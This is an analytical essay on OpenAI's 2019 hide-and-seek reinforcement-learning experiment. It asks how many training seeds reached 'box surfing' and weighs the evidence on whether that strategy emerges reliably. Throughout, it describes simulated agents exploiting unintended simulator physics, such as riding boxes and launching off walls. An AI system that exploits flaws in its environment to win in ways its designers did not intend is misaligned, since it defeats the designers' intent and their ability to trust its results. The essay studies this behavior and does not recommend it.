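# How many training runs reached box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

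## The game, its six strategies, and what a seed is

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents learned hide-and-seek by playing against each other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six strategies that appeared one after another during training, most of them responses to the previous one. The fifth is box surfing, in which a seeker stands on a box and rides it across the arena to where the hiders have shut themselves in. The designers had not planned for it. Bowen Baker, who led the research, said in Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that box surfing probably surprised the team most.

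### The rules

Each team has one to three agents, which move about a square floor in a physics simulator. The floor holds boxes and ramps that agents can move, as well as fixed walls and rooms. One game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40 percent), the seekers cannot move while the hiders run off or rearrange the objects. Neither team earns any reward during this preparation phase.

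Scoring covers the remaining 144 frames. Every hider receives +1 when all the hiders are out of sight and -1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other term in the score is a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Using an object therefore helps an agent only if it affects whether seekers can see hiders. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that agents get no reward for touching a box, climbing a ramp or building a wall.

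In every frame, an agent chooses how to move, whether to grab and whether to lock. Grabbing attaches the agent to the nearest object within a short reach until the agent lets go. Locking freezes an object in place, and the other team can't move or unlock it. Both teams can grab and lock, but the hiders have 96 frames alone with the objects, so in practice they lock first.

### How the agents learn

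The agents learned their tactics by trial and error instead of having them programmed. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Each agent acts according to a policy, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and remembers and outputs a probability for each available action. The agent then picks its action at random according to those probabilities. After each batch of games, the training algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions with better results than expected become more probable. At first the agents act almost aimlessly, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* likened the first games to the scurrying of confused toddlers.

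The agents learned through self-play, in which a program trains against current or past copies of itself instead of a fixed adversary or a human. One set of weights controlled all the agents on both teams, though each agent acted on its own observations and memory. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explained that self-play is attractive because the opponent is always of about the right difficulty, neither hopelessly strong nor too weak to learn from.

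The word "autocurricula" in the OpenAI paper's title also comes from Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a program can learn something too hard to learn directly. An autocurriculum is a sequence created by competing agents instead of a researcher, as each agent's improvement gives its opponents a new problem to solve. When the hiders get better, the seekers' old strategies stop working, so the seekers have to find new ones, which then defeat what the hiders were doing.

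This mechanism gives a reason to expect new strategies but doesn't guarantee them. Leibo and colleagues pointed to games like rock-paper-scissors, where each change of strategy also provokes another, but the players only cycle through the same few. Self-play can cycle in the same way if the policy forgets how to beat an opponent it used to beat. So we can't conclude that a particular late strategy had to appear just because the process is called an "autocurriculum".

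### The six stages

In stage 1, the hiders learn to run away and the seekers learn to chase them, and the objects play no useful part. This is hard for the hiders, because the seekers need to see only one of them, and a decent pursuer will have at least one in view much of the time.

The hiders solve this in stage 2 by building forts. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together, sometimes against existing walls, and lock them to enclose themselves. Once released, the seekers can't see any hiders, so skill at chasing hardly helps them. They can't move the locked boxes, and according to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb unaided.

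But the shelter has no roof. In stage 3, ramp use, a seeker pushes a ramp against the shelter, runs up it and drops in. Seekers can now use any ramp the hiders have left loose to get inside.

Stage 4 is ramp defense. Before building their shelter, the hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where the shelter will stand, and lock them there. Quanta Magazine also describes a variant in which the hiders pull the ramps inside the fort. Either way, the seekers can't open the shelter or bring a ramp to it. According to the same article, the researchers suspected that the agents had now exhausted the game's possibilities.

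The hiders had left the remaining boxes unlocked. In stage 5, box surfing, a seeker climbs a locked ramp onto one of these boxes and rides it to the shelter. Locking a ramp doesn't stop seekers from climbing it, so they can ride any unlocked box within reach of it.

Stage 6, surf defense, is the last strategy named in the paper. The hiders respond to box surfing by locking the boxes as well as the ramps before they build the shelter. If they do this in time, the seekers have nothing left to move.

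The order of the stages affects how often the late ones appear. Seekers with a loose ramp don't need to surf, because pushing the ramp to the fort is simpler. Surfing becomes useful only once the hiders have taken that option away, and locking every box becomes useful only once seekers surf. A training run that never reached ramp defense would therefore be very weak evidence about box surfing, because the seekers would have had little pressure to learn it. Surfing also depends on the variant of stage 4. If the hiders shut the ramps inside their fort, the seekers have nothing to climb, but if the hiders park them at the edge, the seekers can still use them to start surfing.

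### How box surfing works

In box surfing, the hiders have locked a ramp at the edge of the play area and left at least one box unlocked. A seeker pushes that box next to the ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves towards the hiders as it normally would, and the box moves with it. At the shelter the seeker can drop inside, but it may not need to, because it is rewarded for seeing the hiders and, as Quanta Magazine observes, the height also lets it see over walls.

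Riding the box is the odd step, because a person who stands on a crate and pulls at it gets nowhere. The crate pulls back on the person with equal force, and the two forces cancel. To move both, something has to push against the outside world, normally feet against the ground. The simulated agents have no feet. They move by applying forces to themselves, according to a summary of the work by Packt Hub, a technology news site. The simulator adds a horizontal force to the agent's body without applying an equal and opposite force to anything else.

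On the floor this makes no visible difference, and the agent appears to walk. But it lets an agent on top of a box move the box it is standing on. Grabbing the box joins the two into what is in effect one body, and the movement force acts on that body from outside. If the force is F, the friction between box and floor is f, and the masses are m (agent) and M (box), the pair accelerates at (F - f) / (m + M) whenever F is larger than f. This acceleration doesn't depend on where the agent is standing. Baker and colleagues give the same explanation without the algebra, saying that the environment lets an agent move together with a box whether or not the agent is on the ground.

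Box surfing is what people usually mean by exploiting a simulator, although the code doesn't forbid seekers from climbing on boxes or grabbing them from above. The designers had in mind a game where agents move roughly as bodies do, but the game they wrote also allows surfing. In the paper's discussion section, Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies" in the environment's design that agents proved skilled at exploiting, and they call for ways of generating environments without such "unwanted behaviors". OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. In a tweet of 17 September 2019, reproduced by The Sociable, it said that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

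That last phrase is a little strong for box surfing. The movement force worked as the designers had specified, and the surprise was its combination with a grab at a height. Other tricks came closer to breaking the physics. Packt Hub lists hiders who abused the simulator's handling of contact between objects to get ramps out of the play area, and seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. It also lists hiders who, in rare cases, took a box and ran away with it endlessly in versions of the game without the penalty for leaving. Box surfing is the only one of these oddities that the paper also counts as a stage, so the paper treats it both as evidence of sophisticated tool use and as a flaw to remove from future environments.

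### What a seed changes

A computer produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed, so changing the seed changes the numbers. Researchers also use "seed" loosely to mean one independent training run, so "three seeds" means three runs with the same settings but different random numbers.

Chance enters a hide-and-seek run in several places. The program fills the network with random weights before training, so two runs begin with different untrained policies. During play, each agent draws its actions from the probabilities its policy produces, so even agents with identical policies in identical rooms would soon act differently. The program also generates a new arena for each episode, with different rooms and starting positions. This variation within a run is called environment randomization. Every run has it, but the sequence of arenas differs from one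 seed to the next. When training is spread over many machines, small differences in timing can add variation that no seed controls.

Everything else stays the same: the rules and rewards, the movement force, the learning algorithm, the size of the network, the number of games in each batch, and the code. So if two seeds end differently, the difference is due to chance. If somebody changes the batch size and box surfing fails to appear, that result is about batch size and does not belong in the same count.

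When a run reaches box surfing depends partly on chance. A seeker has to stumble on a version of the manoeuvre that brings reward before the algorithm can reinforce it, and Leibo and colleagues note that, in general, more complex behaviours are less likely to arise spontaneously. Suppose, for illustration, that the manoeuvre has five steps and that a seeker has a one-in-ten chance of taking each step after completing the previous one. It would then complete the full sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If earlier training has already made seekers more likely to push boxes and climb ramps, so that two of the five steps happen half the time, the figure is about one in 4,000. Small differences in what a policy has already learned can therefore make the first success come much earlier or later, and a run that stops before then will show no surfing.

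Each training run counts as one test of whether surfing was bound to emerge, however many games it contains, because the policy carries over from one game to the next. Once seekers surf reliably, thousands of later games with surfing all result from the same discovery. The paper's main figures plot three runs. The remaining question is how many runs reached the late stages, and out of how many in total.

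## What the paper and its materials report about individual seeds

Baker and colleagues' paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describes six stages and plots three runs, but it does not state how many runs reached box surfing. OpenAI's announcement doesn't either. Only a few statements bear on the question.

| Claim | Number of runs stated | Outcome stated for individual seeds |
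|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: agents go through six stages (graph of reward during training) | 3 | None in words; a dotted line for each run |
| Baker and colleagues: agents' use of objects changes with the stages (graphs of movement and locking) | 3 | None in words; a dotted line for each run |
| Baker and colleagues and OpenAI: "as many as six" strategies emerge | None | None |
| Baker and colleagues: four stages begin after given numbers of episodes | None | None |
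| Baker and colleagues: agents with separate networks also reach six stages | None | None |
| Baker and colleagues: three sets of randomization settings reach six stages | None | None |
| OpenAI: training with small batches never reached ramp defense in the episodes allowed | None | None |
| Quanta Magazine: surf defense emerged after 458 million games | None | None |
| Packt Hub, from OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours: hiders ran off with a box "in rare cases" | None | None, and the exploit is a different one |

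The only number of runs in the table is three, which comes from two captions. One is for a graph of reward against episodes, on an axis that goes up to 500 million. The other is for a pair of graphs of how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. According to both captions, the graphs show the mean of three runs, with a dotted line for each seed.

OpenAI published curves for individual seeds, drawn as dotted lines, but did not specify in the captions which stage each one reached. Three is the number of runs included in the mean, which doesn't show how many of them produced box surfing.

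The wording around the graphs doesn't help much. According to the reward graph's caption, agents go through six stages. The caption doesn't qualify this, so a reader could easily take it to cover all three runs. The wording in the body of the paper is more careful. There, agents go through "as many as six", which normally means a maximum and so suggests that some agents stopped earlier.

Some runs stopped before the last strategy, but under different settings. The researchers also trained agents in a simpler environment, for which *OpenAI*, a student report on the experiment (Ortega and Rodríguez, 2019), lists only four strategies. The last is ramp defense, in which the hiders pull the ramp into their room, after which the game gets stuck. Training with small batches also stopped short. These cases are enough to explain "as many as six" even if every seed in the main setting reached the last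 strategy, though the phrase would also fit if one or two didn't.

According to VITAlab's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019), a set of reading notes posted the day after the release, the researchers found that agents "always came up with the same strategies". This would nearly answer the question if it came from OpenAI, but it is a reader's paraphrase with no count behind it, and Baker and colleagues make no claim that strong in their text.

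### When each stage began

Baker and colleagues report that hiders began building forts after about 25 million episodes and seekers began using ramps after another 75 million. The hiders learned to defend against ramps 10 million episodes later, at about 110 million in total. Box surfing began 380 million episodes after the start of training. About 270 million of those episodes, or 71 percent, came after the hiders had learned to defend against ramps.

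The text doesn't specify whether these figures describe one run, a typical run or the mean of the three, and the number of runs we can conclude reached surfing depends on which it is. If the figures average the times at which surfing began in each run, all three runs must have reached it, because a run without surfing has no starting time to average. If they mark the point where the averaged curve bent, a single run could have produced the bend. If they come from one run chosen as an example, they don't show whether the other two reached surfing.

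The evidence about individual seeds is mixed. The graphs of movement and locking show one set of six numbered phases for all three seeds. This suggests that the three runs changed strategy at roughly similar times, but the researchers could also have placed the boundaries based on the mean or on one run.

In a separate comparison of training scales, the default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defense, as VentureBeat reported when the paper came out. This is about 20 percent more than the 110 million that the stage timings add up to. The two figures may come from different runs, or the researchers may have used a stricter standard for one of them, such as counting ramp defense only once it was a settled habit rather than when it first appeared. Either way, the timings in the text can't be a fixed property of the default setup.

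This matters more for box surfing because it comes so late. A run 20 percent slower than the published timing would start surfing at 456 million episodes, before the graph ends at 500 million. A run a third slower would start at about 507 million, so on that graph it would look the same as a run with no surfing.

Among press reports, Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games and surf defense at 458 million. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) puts surf defense at 480 million. *Ready or Not*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts box surfing at around 450 million, about 70 million games later than the paper does.

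The press figures may all come from a single timeline rather than from different seeds, with some writers quoting the start of a range of episodes and others the end. Ortega and Rodríguez give such a range for each strategy in the simpler environment. For example, door blocking runs from 2.69 to 8.62 million episodes, and ramp use from 8.62 to 14.5 million. If OpenAI presented the main environment in the same way, box surfing might have run from just under 390 million to 458 million, and surf defense from there to about 480 million. This is a guess, but it assumes less than the idea that several journalists heard about different runs and none of them mentioned it.

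Journalists also reported the numbers inaccurately. According to TechTalks, hiders locked the ramps "a couple hundred million" matches after seekers learned to use them, but Baker and colleagues report 10 million. Disagreements between press reports are therefore poor evidence about how much the seeds varied.

The September 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper both report box surfing after 380 million episodes. In the 2019 wording, preserved in KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019), seekers "jump on top of the box". In the 2020 version, they use the ramp to move on top of it, and a longer explanation of the movement force follows. The new passage makes the mechanics of surfing clearer but still doesn't include the number of runs in which it happened.

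### Why the curves don't settle the count

Tracing each dotted line would show how many runs reached box surfing only if box surfing produced a pattern in the data that nothing else produces. None of the published measurements is that specific.

Reward is the least informative. Let h be the share of the 144 scored frames in which all the hiders are out of sight. Each hider then earns 144h - 144(1 - h), or 144(2h - 1), as long as nobody leaves the play area. Suppose that h is 0.7 before surfing begins, so that each hider earns about 58 points per episode. In one run, seekers learn to surf and do so in a fifth of episodes, and in those episodes h falls to 0.2. The average over all episodes is now 0.6, and the hiders' reward drops to about 29. In another run, the seekers never surf but become better at catching hiders before they are safely inside, and this also brings h down to 0.6. The two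 reward curves would end at the same height. (These numbers are invented; the formula follows from the rules of the game.)

Baker and colleagues report in a footnote that hider reward keeps decreasing even after hiders discover surf defense. They think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock all the boxes. A dotted line that keeps falling therefore doesn't show that a run failed to reach stage 6. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that reward is an insufficient measure of progress when agents compete.

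The graph of object movement is more useful here, because a surfing seeker moves a box. For each game, the researchers recorded the largest distance any box moved, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. Baker and colleagues write that box movement in the main phase shows "a slight increase" when seekers learn to surf.

The slight increase is unsurprising because agents could already push loose boxes around, and the measurement doesn't separate boxes that seekers push from boxes they ride. Surfing may also happen in only some games. If it added five metres to the largest distance but happened in one game out of ten, the average would rise by half a metre, in a play area 18 metres across. OpenAI also pointed out that a record of absolute movement doesn't show which direction agents moved in. The data therefore can't distinguish a box moving towards the hiders' shelter from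 one moving towards a corner.

Averaging over seeds makes the mean line even harder to interpret. A rise of half a metre in the mean could come from three runs that each rose by half a metre, or from one that rose by a metre and a half and two that didn't change. The dotted lines would distinguish these cases if the rise were large compared with each line's normal fluctuation. If the rise were slight, a reader would have to judge whether each seed's line had risen at all.

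The number of boxes locked during the preparation phase is probably the best published indicator of box surfing. It rises when hiders learn surf defense, and hiders have little other reason to use their 96 frames to lock boxes that they aren't using for the shelter. A clear late rise in locked boxes on a seed's dotted line would be decent indirect evidence that the seekers in that run had surfed.

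The reverse doesn't hold, because a run might reach surfing and end before the hiders found the defense. By Quanta Magazine's figures, the defense came almost 70 million games after surfing. Hiders had also been locking boxes since stage 2 to build forts, so the defense increased locking rather than introducing it. The increase also depends on team size. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes than a lone hider did when trying to prevent surfing.

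Ramp defense is much easier to recognise because each arena in the main environment has exactly two ramps. Once hiders have learned to lock both, the average number of ramps locked during preparation should approach two. A reader with the curves could check this for each seed with some confidence. Box surfing has no equivalent number, since the arenas hold three to nine boxes and the researchers didn't plot surfing itself.

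Anyone tracing individual runs would also need a rule for what counts as reaching a stage, and the paper gives no numerical test. Suppose that seekers surf in one game out of five in one run and in one out of 200 in another. Seekers in both runs have discovered box surfing, but only those in the first have adopted it as a strategy. A rule requiring surfing in at least 1 percent of games would count only the first run, while a rule requiring a single clear example would count both.

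The team seems to have recognised new behaviour largely by watching the agents play. Yi Wu, one of the researchers, described this in Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) when discussing flaws in the simulator's physics. He said that the team observed the agents and visualized the policy, saw the odd behaviour and then tried to fix it. Baker and colleagues likewise treat qualitative observation as the normal way to follow progress in their environment, and warn that it will become intractable as environments grow. They present the statistics on movement and locking as a way to track many of the stages, but not as definitions of them.

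Box surfing is easy to recognize, because a seeker gliding across the floor on a box is hard to mistake for anything else, but watching games is a less reliable way to establish that surfing didn't happen. If seekers in some run surfed in one game out of 200, an observer would have to watch about 600 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. A count of runs without surfing would therefore depend on how many games somebody watched, and Baker and colleagues don't report that number for each seed.

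### At least four successes, out of an unknown total

We can still infer from the text that at least four runs reached box surfing. Baker and colleagues report six stages for the main setting, so at least one run there must have reached it. Their comparison of randomization settings marks two other settings as reaching six stages, which adds at least one run for each. A variant that gave every agent its own network also reached all six stages, though it needed more episodes, and this adds at least one more run.

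This sum is correct only if no run is counted twice, and there is good reason to think none is. Each run has one set of randomization settings, so it can't belong to two rows of the comparison. Runs of the variant with separate networks must also be distinct from these, because Baker and colleagues state that agents shared their weights in all the experiments they report. OpenAI therefore saw box surfing in more than one run.

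For the main setting alone, the text guarantees only one success in at least three runs, though two or three successes would fit it equally well. The other settings are similarly unclear. If the researchers trained one of them three times and recorded six stages, the entry would be the same whether all three runs got that far or only the best one did.

Four runs are known to have reached box surfing, but the success rate is unknown because nobody has published the total number of runs. If there were only four, that would suggest that surfing appears whenever training lasts long enough, while four successes in 40 runs would suggest that OpenAI was lucky or persistent. OpenAI certainly trained more runs than the three in the graphs. VentureBeat describes a comparison of network sizes in the first version of the paper, in which increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters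 made learning 2.2 times as efficient in its use of episodes. The 2020 text omits this comparison. The comparison of batch sizes also required more runs.

The work described above followed a period of development. The paper's note on contributions credits Baker with the initial environment and the first results in which skills appeared in sequence, and credits him and Ingmar Kanitscheider with the final environment. According to Synced, at least some agents also trained before the researchers introduced the penalty for leaving the play area. It isn't clear that such runs belong in the total, since the rules were different and the researchers may have stopped many early. Turning "at least four" into a percentage would require knowing how many of these runs there were and deciding which to include.

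The code OpenAI released doesn't supply the missing total. Baker and colleagues describe the release as environments and the code for constructing them. It also included some trained policies. Ortega and Rodríguez, who installed the software, could load and watch these but didn't manage to start from an untrained one. Each saved policy comes from one moment in one run. If it surfs, it confirms that this run reached box surfing, but it doesn't show how many other runs OpenAI trained or how they ended.

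### The one mention of rarity

OpenAI mentioned frequency once, in its list of surprising behaviours, where the entry on endless running, in which hiders run away with a box, includes the phrase "in rare cases". The phrase is in the same entry in Packt Hub's copy of the list and in the copy in Ortega and Rodríguez's report. In both copies, the entry directly above describes how seekers box surf but gives no frequency.

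Both exploits involve a box, but different teams use them and they appeared under different rules, so we can't infer the frequency of box surfing from that of endless running. Even for endless running, "rare" is ambiguous, since it could mean that few training runs produced the behaviour or that hiders did it in few games. A reader who remembered the list roughly could easily attach "rare" to the wrong entry, though there is no evidence that anyone has.

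None of the sources discussed here reports whether a majority or a minority of seeds reached box surfing, apart from VITAlab's unsupported "always". The published record leaves open the possibility that surfing appeared in only a few runs.

Baker and Igor Mordatch spoke to Quanta Magazine, Baker spoke to Benson, and Baker and Wu spoke to Synced. The resulting articles cover how many games the agents played, how long training took and how surprised the team was, but none gives a count of seeds. Baker was surprised that the environment allowed box surfing at all. He would have had the same reason for surprise if every run had reached it, so his surprise isn't evidence that it was rare.

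The peer review discussion on OpenReview or the talk at the 2020 conference where OpenAI published the paper could include a count of the runs that reached box surfing, but the table above covers neither. Reviewers often ask how many seeds a result rests on, and authors often answer in more detail than they put in the paper. The conference's page for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* has only the abstract, which refers to "clear evidence of six emergent phases" and gives no number of runs.

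## The case that box surfing emerges reliably

Without a count of seeds, the argument that box surfing was bound to appear has to rest on how the game works and what happened when OpenAI changed it. Baker and colleagues come close to this view in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, where they call the autocurriculum "fairly robust" as long as they randomize the environment.

"Robust" can mean that a result holds when the experiment changes, or that it recurs when the same experiment is repeated with a new seed. Baker and colleagues support their claim by comparing environment settings, so it is mainly about changes to the game. Their claim also covers the whole sequence of strategies, which a researcher could reasonably call "fairly robust" even if most runs reached ramp defense and only some went on to surfing. Leibo, who did not work on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine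 that he saw the game as another "robust example" of innovation through competition. He seems to have meant that it illustrates his idea well, which doesn't depend on how many runs reached each stage.

### The argument from pressure

The argument starts with how the seekers are scored. Suppose the hiders have locked both ramps at the edge of the arena and shut themselves in. If the seekers never see them, they lose a point in each of the 144 scored frames and finish with -144. If a seeker gets a hider in view with k frames left and keeps it there, the total rises by 2k, because each of those frames is worth +1 instead of -1. A seeker that takes 100 frames to reach the shelter on a box therefore improves its team's score from -144 to -56. Seeing a hider for only the last five frames still adds ten points.

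The score doesn't depend on how the seeker got its view, so any route over the wall earns the reward, including box surfing. The reward stays available as long as the hiders keep locking the ramps and leaving boxes loose. In OpenAI's experiment, they did so for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI wrote that each new strategy creates "a previously nonexistent pressure" to progress to the next stage. Baker compared a new skill to a beneficial mutation that one side keeps and everyone else then has to adapt to.

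The first premise, that seekers lose in most rooms once the hiders can lock the ramps, is plausible but needs qualification. A lone hider has to move and lock everything itself in 96 frames, so some games probably still begin with a gap in the shelter or a loose ramp. Seekers can score in those games by chasing or by pushing the ramp, which improves those older skills. The pressure to surf comes from games in which the hiders have closed the shelter and locked the ramps but left the spare boxes unlocked.

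Seekers can also need a new strategy but have no way to develop one, if the hiders in some run settle on pulling the ramps into the fort. Two seeds could differ in this way even if both had reached ramp defense.

The researchers could have made the pressure argument after ramp defense, since they knew the scoring rules and had watched the two teams answer each other's strategies several times. But they suspected that the agents were finished, and didn't predict surfing. The argument is much more convincing to somebody who already knows that an agent can move a box while standing on it.

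### From reward to discovery

The word "pressure" also wrongly suggests that the learning algorithm pushes losing seekers toward a new strategy. If the seekers lose by 144 points whatever they do, the algorithm has no better action to reinforce until one of them surfs a box by accident.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) show how serious this problem can be in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. One of the researchers, Yi Wu, worked on hide-and-seek at OpenAI. They analyze a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has to win n rounds in a row to earn a point, and any loss or draw ends the game with nothing for either side. If both players choose at random, the chance of winning every round is 1/3ⁿ, which for ten rounds is one in 59,049. The number of samples needed to learn the game therefore grows exponentially with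 n when every game starts from the first round. When the researchers kept the same rules and rewards but restarted games from stored positions that the players had already visited, the number grew only in proportion to n.

Box surfing resembles the later rounds of that game because pushing a box to a ramp, climbing the ramp and stepping from it onto the box each earn nothing by themselves. But hide-and-seek doesn't end after a wrong move, so a seeker can keep bumping into boxes and ramps until time runs out. An incomplete surf may also earn something, because a seeker that drifts halfway across the arena on a box might see a hider without reaching the shelter.

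The amount of play also supports the case for reliability. Each seeker had about 39 billion frames to try things during the roughly 270 million games between ramp defense and surfing. An accidental surf with a one in 100 million chance per game would happen two or three times on average over that period. That might still be too few for the strategy to take hold, since one lucky game changes the network only slightly and later training can undo the change. Accidental surfs have to be frequent enough for the algorithm to make the next one more likely before the effect of the last one fades.

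The published timings suggest that this search was the slow part, since the seekers needed about 27 times as many games to get past locked ramps as the hiders had needed to start locking them. Both teams stood to gain a lot, so the difference in reward probably doesn't explain the delay. Locking a ramp is a short addition to what hiders already do, whereas surfing is a long sequence that earns a reward only near the end. The argument from pressure therefore gives better reason to expect seekers to surf eventually than to expect them to surf before a run ends.

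### Seven environment settings

Baker and colleagues also describe the discovery of tool use as "a difficult exploration problem". In an appendix, they compare seven settings that differ in how much the game varies between episodes. They kept the batch size constant and report how many stages emerged in each setting.

In the most varied setting, which changes the walls, boxes, team sizes and starting positions, the agents reached six stages, including box surfing. They also reached six in two other settings that had less of this variation but kept the random walls. Box surfing therefore doesn't need every kind of variation in the main experiment.

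Surfing didn't emerge in the other four settings, which had no random walls. The agents reached only four stages in some of these settings and only two in others, including the one where everything was fixed.

A run that stopped at the second stage is little evidence about surfing itself, because it stopped long before surfing could have become useful. The hiders had learned to build forts, but the seekers hadn't learned to get in with a ramp, so the hiders had no reason to lock the ramps.

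A run that stopped at four stages is a bigger problem for the argument from pressure. The hiders had learned to defend against ramps, so the seekers had reason to look for another way in, but that pressure wasn't enough for them to find surfing. Either they had no usable route, or they had one and didn't discover it before training ended.

The table contains some evidence that the outcome depends more on the setting than on the seed. All three settings with random walls reached six stages, and none of the other four did. If walls made no difference and three of the seven settings reached six stages by chance, those three would be exactly the ones with random walls about 3 percent of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three settings from seven. If seeds with the same settings often ended very differently, the table would probably look messier. The 3 percent makes the evidence look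 somewhat stronger than it is, though, because walls are only one of several features that a reader could pick out after seeing the results.

### How random walls could lead to a first surf

It isn't obvious why walls should matter so much to a seeker standing on a box. One conjecture is that varied arenas occasionally make box surfing easier to discover. The hiders might leave a ramp next to a loose box, or a wall might hold the box still while a seeker climbs. The seeker would then need to complete only the last few steps by accident.

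Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that seekers surf by accident once in a billion games in ordinary arenas and once in a million in favorable ones, and that 1 percent of arenas are favorable. Over 270 million games, a run that mixes the two kinds has about a 95 percent chance of at least one accidental surf, compared with about 24 percent for a run that uses a single ordinary arena throughout. A run in a single favorable arena would have an even higher chance, but designers who didn't know about surfing would have no reason to choose one.

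If this is right, randomization would make surfing appear more reliably as well as sooner. Every seed would draw its arenas from the same mixture, so no run would depend on whether one particular arena suited surfing.

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect support. They applied their method of restarting from selected positions to the simpler hide-and-seek environment, where OpenAI's agents had stopped at ramp defense. While agents are learning to build forts, the method favors games that begin with the hiders near a box, because agents learn quickly from these. The agents reached all four stages with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. But OpenAI's program drew starting positions at random, so any benefit in its experiment would have been smaller. The four stages also end before box surfing, so the result shows only that starting positions can greatly affect how fast agents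 learn to use objects.

Another conjecture is that removing the walls leaves seekers with too few loose boxes to surf on, however well they explore. Walls let hiders enclose themselves with fewer boxes. In an open arena, hiders may need most of the boxes for their fort, and seekers can't surf on a locked box.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Adding boxes to an arena without walls should bring surfing back if the problem is a shortage of loose boxes. If the problem is that lucky arrangements are too rare, extra boxes would help less than starting some games with a box beside a locked ramp. OpenAI's release, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, adds walls, boxes and ramps through separate modules, so another laboratory could build both kinds of arena, but it would need its own training system.

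### Agents with separate networks

All the agents in the main experiment share one network, so a seeker can use what the network learned while controlling hiders. This includes how to move boxes precisely, since hiders spend much of the game pushing boxes into place. That skill could have helped seekers learn to surf sooner.

The agents that Baker and colleagues trained with separate networks also reached all six stages, but they needed more games. This is because in a game of three against three, a shared network learns from six agents' experience, while a separate network learns from one agent's. A separate seeker network also has to learn to handle boxes without any practice as a hider.

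Box surfing appeared even when the agents didn't share weights, so sharing weights isn't necessary for it. This result is better evidence of robustness than a run with another small change to the arena would be, because separate weights change how the agents learn and make the task harder for them. It also shows that some changes can delay the late stages without preventing them. If OpenAI had stopped training these agents after as many games as the shared network needed, the run might have looked like a failure.

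### Whether success in different settings counts as replication

However, the comparison gives one outcome for each setting without the number of runs, and the result for separate networks also omits that number.

A defender of the reliability view can reply that the four or more runs known to have reached surfing covered four different conditions. Scientists often consider success under changed conditions stronger replication than an exact repeat, because it also shows that the result didn't depend on one precise setup. Surfing is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke of one seed or one exact mixture of arenas.

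The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs are behind each result. Suppose every run had a 50 percent chance of reaching surfing in each of the four conditions. If OpenAI trained one run per condition, surfing would appear in all four only about 6 percent of the time, so a rate as low as 50 percent would start to look doubtful. If OpenAI trained three runs per condition and reported the furthest stage any of them reached, surfing would appear in all four about 59 percent of the time, and the results would be unremarkable. The main setting had at least three runs, so its reported result could be the furthest stage that any of them reached.

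Much lower success rates fit the results less well. If only one run in ten reached surfing, OpenAI would have needed about 18 runs in each condition to have a better than even chance of seeing it in all four. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that surfing was very rare with random walls, but it doesn't show whether half the runs reach surfing or nearly all of them do.

The four conditions are also closely related. The researchers may have kept the main environment partly because interesting behavior appeared there during development. The variants inherit most of its design, including the movement force that makes surfing possible. Success in all four conditions is therefore good evidence that surfing still emerges when the features OpenAI varied are changed, but it is no evidence about what would happen if the shared features changed.

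## The case that box surfing depends on particular conditions

Box surfing needs at least one of those shared features. Agents can push themselves along even when they aren't standing on the floor. If they couldn't, a seeker that grabbed the box beneath it would go nowhere, and no seed would produce box surfing. The designers chose this rule without knowing that it allowed surfing.

The failed and altered runs in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* support a broader version of this argument. To reach even ramp defense in a reasonable time, the agents needed large batches of games, a training aid with access to the whole arena, suitable boxes and shared locks. Surfing then required the hiders to leave a ramp and a loose box where seekers could use them, although the hiders had other ways to win. On this reading, surfing depended on many conditions besides competition, and agents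 in a slightly different setup might have stopped at stage 3 or 4.

### Small batches

The batch size is the amount of play that the training algorithm uses for each update of the network's weights. Baker and colleagues count it in chunks of ten consecutive time steps. Runs with batches of 32,000 chunks or more all needed roughly the same number of games to reach ramp defense, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 didn't reach it.

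A likely reason is that smaller batches give a noisier estimate of which actions work. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is twice as large with 8,000 chunks as with 32,000. If one chunk in 4,000 showed a hider doing something useful with a ramp, a batch of 8,000 would contain two examples on average, and about 14 percent of batches would contain none. With 32,000 chunks, only about one batch in 3,000 would contain none. Small batches allow more updates from the same number of games, but more of those updates would reinforce actions that went well by luck.

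If this is right, surfing should be even more sensitive to batch size than ramp defense, since accidental surfs are presumably much rarer than accidental ramp locks. A batch size just large enough for stage 4 could be too small for stage 5. This is an extrapolation, because the published comparison stops at stage 4.

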